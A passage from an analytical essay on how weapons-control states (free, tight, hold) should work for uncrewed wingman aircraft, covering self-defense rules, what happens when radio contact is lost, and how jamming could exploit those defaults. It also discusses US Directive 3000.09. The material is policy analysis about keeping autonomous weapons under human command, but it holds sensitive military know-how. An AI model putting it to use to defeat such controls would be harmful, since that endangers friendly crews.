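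The pilot's screen has little room for such details. Hayhurst and colleagues note that pilots in demonstrations have used handheld tablets to exchange data with prototype wingmen, and that a 14-inch screen can show only a limited amount of information. They suggest that brain-computer interfaces might eventually remove this limit. A simpler remedy would be to show one line for the whole group as long as every wingman has confirmed the same state, and to single out any wingman that has not. The pilot would then have to look closely only when something was wrong.

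The aircraft should keep a log as well. Khachatryan wants systems to record the times of warnings and human overrides, so that investigators can tell whether people used the time they had. If the log also showed when an order left the controller, reached the wingman and took effect, investigators could tell whether a delay came from the person's decision or the radio link.

### Changing the state too often

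After each change of state, some units apply the new state while others still apply the old one. The right state depends on who is in the sky, so a commander may want to change it every few minutes, but more frequent changes mean that units spend more time applying different states. If a change takes 90 seconds to reach everybody, units are applying different states 15% of the time when the commander changes the state every 10 minutes, and half the time when she changes it every 3 minutes. Pilots can't rely on either state if it changes that often.

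Each change also adds a chance that a wingman will miss an order. With the 98% figure and no repeats, the chance that at least one wingman will miss at least one of six orders is about 62%. With one independent repeat of each order, it falls to about 2%.

People also have to keep up with the changes. In the experiment with four drones, performance dropped when the number of unexpected events rose from 7 to 13 in half an hour. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2013) raises a similar concern, that software that keeps producing new plans for a group of vehicles could overload the person working with it. A state that changes every few minutes would give a pilot one more thing to track, and she might start to ignore the announcements.

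A minimum interval between changes would help, but it should apply only to loosening. If a commander has just declared weapons free and then sees friendly bombers, she must be able to tighten the state immediately. The rule could then make her wait, say, five minutes before loosening it again, unless an attack was clearly under way.

Some changes need no urgent message, because commanders usually know roughly when their own bombers are due back. A wingman could take off with an instruction to go to weapons tight from 14:20 to 14:50, and it would use its clock to make the change even if the radio failed. Loosening the state at 14:50 is riskier because the bombers may be late, like the jets that the *Gettysburg* fired on. A wingman should therefore tighten on schedule but stay at weapons tight until someone confirms that the last bomber has landed.

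## Self-defense and lost contact with no crew aboard

An uncrewed wingman that switches to a more restrictive weapons control status on schedule after its radio fails is still following an order given before takeoff. Two older rules let a crewed unit fire without a new order. Any unit may defend itself, even under weapons hold, and a missile battery that loses all communications continues under the last rules and status it received, with its commander taking full responsibility. The first rule presupposes people in the unit to protect, and the second a commander present who can reconsider, but an uncrewed wingman has neither aboard.

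### Whether a unit may defend an empty aircraft

The US standing rules of engagement are a partly classified Joint Chiefs instruction from 2005, CJCSI 3121.01B. The public part gives unit commanders the right and the duty to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act includes an attack on US forces, or on other designated persons or property. A unit could therefore argue that it may use force to defend an uncrewed wingman either because the aircraft is part of "US forces" or because a commander has designated it as property to defend. The first argument seems strong enough for a combat aircraft in formation, and a commander who doubts it can use the second.

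Crews already defend equipment. In 2003, Patriot batteries could engage anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the radar rather than the van where the crew sits. Because the van is close to the radar, defending the radar also largely protected the crew. Defending an uncrewed wingman 20 miles ahead of the nearest pilot does not protect the pilot in the same way.

Who holds the right of self-defense also matters. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-authoritative doctrine advisory, describes self-defense as friendly forces defending themselves with their own "organic" weapons and systems. The most natural way to apply this is to treat the whole flight as the unit defending itself. The flight lead then holds the right of self-defense, and the uncrewed wingman is one of the weapons she can use. The software has no right of its own and can only carry out the part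 of the decision that she and her commanders have made in advance.

Commanders could also give an uncrewed aircraft no authority to fire in self-defense, as they have done with crewed weapons. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defense, although the batteries had soldiers in them.

### Defending the crewed aircraft beside it

The standing rules allow a unit to defend other US forces in the vicinity. According to the U.S. Air Force advisory, however, self-defense "may or may not extend to defense of others", and the special instructions for an operation normally specify which applies. A pilot therefore can't assume that her uncrewed wingman may fire to protect her under weapons hold. She has to check the instructions before takeoff, and someone has to load the same rule into the wingman.

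If she sees the attack coming, she can order the shot, because weapons hold allows firing on order. The self-defense exception matters when she hasn't seen the attack or is turning too hard to use a tablet.

The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 let supervised autonomous weapons skip the senior review only for the static defense of crewed installations and the "onboard defense" of crewed platforms. An uncrewed wingman would have needed the review to protect an F-22, because it is not on board the F-22, and to protect itself, because it has no crew. The 2023 version exempts both uses under certain conditions, including that an operator supervises the weapon and the target is materiel.

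Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, goes through the new text paragraph by paragraph in *Noteworthy*. He points out that the military could now put a supervised weapon like Aegis on an uncrewed vehicle without special approval. The new text drops the old rule that kept people next to the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned.

Scharre also takes "materiel targets" to mean objects such as aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles, not people. That favors the broad reading, under which a wingman could use the exemption to fire at an attacking fighter as well as its missile, though Scharre doesn't discuss crewed aircraft.

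The exemptions determine only which officials must approve the weapon before the Air Force builds and fields it. A wingman could qualify for an exemption and still have no permission to fire under that day's special instructions.

### Should weapons hold permit defensive shots?

One argument for letting uncrewed wingmen fire in self-defense without a pilot's approval is that a busy pilot may not approve a shot in time. A missile that averages 1,000 meters per second covers 30 kilometers in half a minute. An enemy who learns that wingmen at weapons hold never shoot back can destroy them one at a time, then attack the pilots they were supposed to protect. Allowing these shots would also be consistent with what everyone in the force has learned, which is that weapons hold preserves self-defense. A pilot who counts on a wingman to fight back may be badly surprised if it doesn't.

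The argument against a self-defense exception is that several of the worst mistakes have been acts of self-defense. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed that a missile was coming at them, and the captain of the *Gettysburg* thought he was defending his ship. In the F-16 incident of 2003, an American pilot fired on an American radar because it had locked on to him. Software with a self-defense exception would have to make the same judgment about friendly aircraft, which sometimes turn toward the wingman, lock on to it by mistake, or fire missiles past it at another target. A commander may declare weapons hold to keep returning friendly bombers safe near the wingmen, but if the exception is broad, the bombers are safe only as long as nothing they do resembles an attack.

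A crew in that position risks a wrong shot to save itself, whereas an uncrewed wingman would risk someone's life only to save an airframe. A simple calculation shows how much this difference should change the standard of evidence for firing.

Let *q* be the chance that the apparent attacker is really friendly. Let *V* be the number of wingmen that a commander would give up to save one friendly crew. Suppose that a defensive shot is as likely to save the wingman, if the target is hostile, as it is to kill the crew, if the target is friendly. Firing is then worthwhile only if

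(1 − *q*) > *V* × *q*, which means *q* < 1 / (1 + *V*)

A pilot defending herself against another crewed aircraft risks one crew to save another, so 1 replaces *V*, and she should fire if the attacker is more likely hostile than not. If the commander would give up 50 uncrewed wingmen to save one crew, a wingman should fire in self-defense only if the chance of a mistake is below about 2%.

That is too strict, because an enemy who survives will attack somebody else. Suppose each hostile aircraft that gets away has a 10% chance of killing a friendly crew later. Stopping it is then worth 1 wingman plus 10% of 50, or 6 wingmen, and the limit on *q* rises to 6/56, or about 11%. Even if the chance is 50%, the limit is only about 34%. The numbers are invented, but firing to save a wingman clearly requires better evidence than firing to save a pilot.

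A defensive shot needs less justification when the missile is heading for the F-22, because there is then a crew at risk on both sides. If commanders allow only one kind of defensive shot under weapons hold, it should be a shot to protect the F-22.

Another way to narrow the exception is to let a wingman at weapons hold shoot at incoming missiles but not at aircraft. A missile has no crew, so the shot endangers nobody if the identification is right. But both Patriot shootdowns began when a computer reported a missile where there was none. The software could require more evidence, for example that the wingman's own sensors detected the launch and that the object is flying faster than any friendly aircraft can. This rule would probably protect friendly pilots better than it would protect the wingman, because an air-to-air missile is small, fast and therefore hard to hit. The wingman could still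 turn away and release decoys without permission to fire.

Whatever commanders choose, "weapons hold" may mean something different for an uncrewed wingman than for the crewed fighter next to it. Friendly pilots need to know which meaning applies before they fly past an aircraft.

### No commander to take over

The Joint Chiefs of Staff let a battery that has lost contact keep its last weapons control status because its commander can notice that the situation has changed. Near Karbala in 2003, the officers of one such battery had authority to shoot at fifteen apparent missiles and chose not to. An uncrewed wingman that lost contact would have the same authority but no officers aboard to decide against firing.

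It would also have less information. When contact fails, the wingman stops receiving other units' tracks and labels, so its picture of the sky gets worse just when nobody can correct it. How much this matters depends on the state:

- Under weapons free, fewer friendly labels are arriving, so the wingman may fire on more of the friendly aircraft around it.
- Under weapons tight with the aircraft identifying targets, it carries on with its own labels.
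- Under weapons tight with a person identifying targets, its permission runs out by itself. It may attack the targets that someone has already labelled, but nobody can label new ones.
- Under weapons hold, no order to fire can reach it, which leaves only self-defense, if it has that exception.

The third arrangement is the only permissive one that becomes safer when the radio fails, which is another reason to start with it.

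Engineers also need to define "lost contact". Contact should count as lost only when nobody with authority over the aircraft's weapons control status can reach the aircraft. A wingman that can't reach headquarters but can still reach the F-22 has a commander a few miles away, so it hasn't lost contact. If an aircraft's transmitter fails but its receiver works, it should keep obeying orders, even though the controller can't confirm that it received them.

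Very short interruptions should probably not count as lost contact. If the link drops out for one second every minute, and a wingman that has gone to weapons hold needs 10 seconds of confirmation before it returns to weapons free, it would spend 11 seconds of every minute, or 18% of its time, at hold. A grace period of five seconds would prevent this, but in a real loss of contact, a wingman closing on another aircraft at 600 meters per second would get 3 kilometers closer before going to hold.

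### Three defaults in one scenario

After contact fails, a wingman could keep its last state, drop to weapons hold at once, or let a permissive state expire after a set time. In a hypothetical case, a commander orders weapons free at minute 0 because a raid is arriving. Contact with the wingmen fails at minute 4. Friendly bombers arrive at minute 6, and the commander immediately orders weapons tight, but the order can't reach the wingmen until contact returns at minute 15.

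An expiry of 10 minutes could mean two things, because the clock could start when the commander gives the order or when contact fails.

| Default | When weapons free ends | Minutes of weapons free without contact | Minutes in which the bombers are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last state | Minute 15 | 11 | 9 |
| Drop to hold at once | Minute 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Expire 10 minutes after the order | Minute 10 | 6 | 4 |
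| Expire 10 minutes after contact fails | Minute 14 | 10 | 8 |

Starting the clock when contact fails shortens the bombers' exposure by only one minute compared with no expiry. Starting it at the order is better here, but the advantage shrinks if the commander keeps renewing the order. If she had repeated "weapons free" at minute 3, the permission would have lasted until minute 13 and exposed the bombers for seven minutes. Putting a clock time in the order would be clearer. If she had known at minute 0 that the bombers were due at minute 6, she could have ordered weapons free until minute 5.

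Cutting the exposure from nine minutes to four may not save many bombers. With the invented error rates used earlier, 10% of friendly aircraft qualify as targets under weapons free, or two out of 20 bombers. A wingman within range could easily shoot at both in four minutes. A time limit mostly helps friendly aircraft that arrive after it expires, so its length should depend on how soon they might appear.

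If friendly aircraft turn up unannounced at random, about once an hour on average, the chance that at least one group arrives within *t* minutes of the last contact is 1 − e^(−*t*/60). This is about 3% for 2 minutes, 15% for 10 minutes and 39% for half an hour. A commander who would accept a 15% chance of a stale permission could let it stand for 10 minutes after the last contact. When bombers are returning every few minutes, she should allow almost no time.

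When contact returns at minute 15, a wingman that has dropped to hold should report its state and wait for an order rather than go straight back to weapons free. In the scenario, the next order is "tight", and a wingman that had already restored its old permission could have fired before that order arrived.

### Jamming as a way to disarm the wingmen

Dropping to hold at once protects the bombers completely, but an enemy who discovers this default can disarm every wingman with a jammer. Suppose the enemy jams contact at minute 4 and attacks at minute 5, with no friendly bombers around. Wingmen at hold may not fire during the ten minutes until contact returns, except perhaps in self-defense. Wingmen that keep their last state may fire for all ten minutes. If that state expires 10 minutes after the order, they may fire for only the first five minutes of the attack.

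The enemy could instead start jamming at minute 4 and wait until minute 10, when the permission has expired. The expiry does not defeat this tactic, but it makes jamming riskier, because transmitting reveals the jammer's position and six minutes of it clearly warns every crewed fighter and missile battery in the area.

Keeping the last state can help a jammer too. An enemy who knows that the wingmen are at weapons free and that friendly bombers are on their way home can jam the order to tighten weapons control, and the wingmen may then shoot down the bombers.

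CSIS calls the link to an operator the one critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. When electronic warfare cuts the link, most of them crash or drift off course. CSIS wants autonomy that can finish a mission without it. Its evidence comes mainly from Ukraine, where drones now carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. This evidence is a good reason to expect heavy jamming, but it is much less useful for judging whether software cut off from its operator could tell a friendly bomber from a hostile one.

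The right default depends on the situation. Far out over the sea, during a mass missile attack and with no friendly traffic due, a commander might reasonably let wingmen stay weapons free for a long time. Near an air base with bombers returning, they should drop to hold as soon as the grace period ends. For most patrols, a sensible compromise is to have weapons free expire a short time after the order is given. The commander could set the default along with the weapons control status, as in "weapons free until 14:10, then hold if out of contact", and the wingmen would need only a clock to carry it out.

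### What Directive 3000.09 says about lost communications

The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would engage only targets that "an authorized human operator" had already selected. An uncrewed wingman that lost contact could therefore finish an attack that the pilot directing it had already ordered, but it could not start one of its own.

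The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 version no longer contains this rule. Communications trouble appears only in the glossary, which lists "communications degradation" and jamming among the possible causes of failure. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that this list repeats one in the earlier directive. Scharre comments on the wording that replaced the old paragraph on semi-autonomous weapons, but not on the missing sentence.

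The deletion changes less than it appears to. A semi-autonomous wingman that began choosing its own targets when its radio failed would have an autonomous mode, so it would normally need the senior review. The 2012 rule was also never absolute, because senior officials could approve autonomous weapons that fell outside it. But engineers no longer have a plain instruction and must now work out the same result from two definitions.

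The gap is bigger for defensive shots. The exemption for a wingman that defends itself applies only if the weapon is operator-supervised, which by definition means it is designed to let operators end an engagement, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". Since failure can include jamming, a wingman that keeps firing defensively when nobody can reach it arguably does not meet the definition. The manufacturer could reply that the definition concerns how the weapon is designed, not whether operators can reach it throughout a flight. The old sentence would not have settled this, because it covered only semi-autonomous weapons, but a new one could.

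Another provision gives some support for letting the permission expire. It requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of commanders and operators. If they can't, they must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. A wingman that has lost contact can't get that input, so it would have to end the engagement. The 2012 version limited only the time. Scharre concludes from the added limit on area that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". This makes it hard to justify keeping weapons free indefinitely. But a commander could intend the permission to last for the whole flight, and the provision concerns individual engagements more directly than standing permissions.

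The directive also does not require weapons hold as soon as the radio fails. Under its definition of failure, minimizing risk means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" and specifically does not mean "never engaging targets".

Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic criticizes the related deletion of several references to "loss of control". Some of those references concerned unauthorized people taking over a weapon, which the 2023 text still covers in other words. Others were general enough to include a weapon that had stopped responding, so the criticism has some merit here. The White House ordered a revision in June 2026 that could restore the lost-communications rule. Just Security described the revision as still pending in late July.

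### What the Air Force has disclosed

The Air Force has published little, if anything, about what an armed collaborative combat aircraft does when it loses contact. Uncrewed aircraft commonly have a preplanned route for this, such as returning to base or circling over a safe point, but the route does not determine whether the aircraft may fire on the way.

The service's statement that only a human operator decides to fire suggests that a jet that loses contact will not attack anything new. That would amount to switching to weapons hold as soon as contact fails, which would leave the jet vulnerable to jamming. But the same release allows the aircraft to run the firing sequence within parameters a pilot has set. If a pilot authorizes shots at any enemy fighter inside a box for 20 minutes and contact fails after five, the statement leaves unclear whether the authorization still holds for the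 other 15.

The Air Force has a good reason to keep secret the details of what an uncrewed aircraft does by default when it loses contact, since an enemy who knew them could work out what jamming would achieve. The Air Force could still disclose that a default exists, that a commander can choose it, and that testers have cut the link while friendly aircraft were nearby to see how the uncrewed aircraft behaves.
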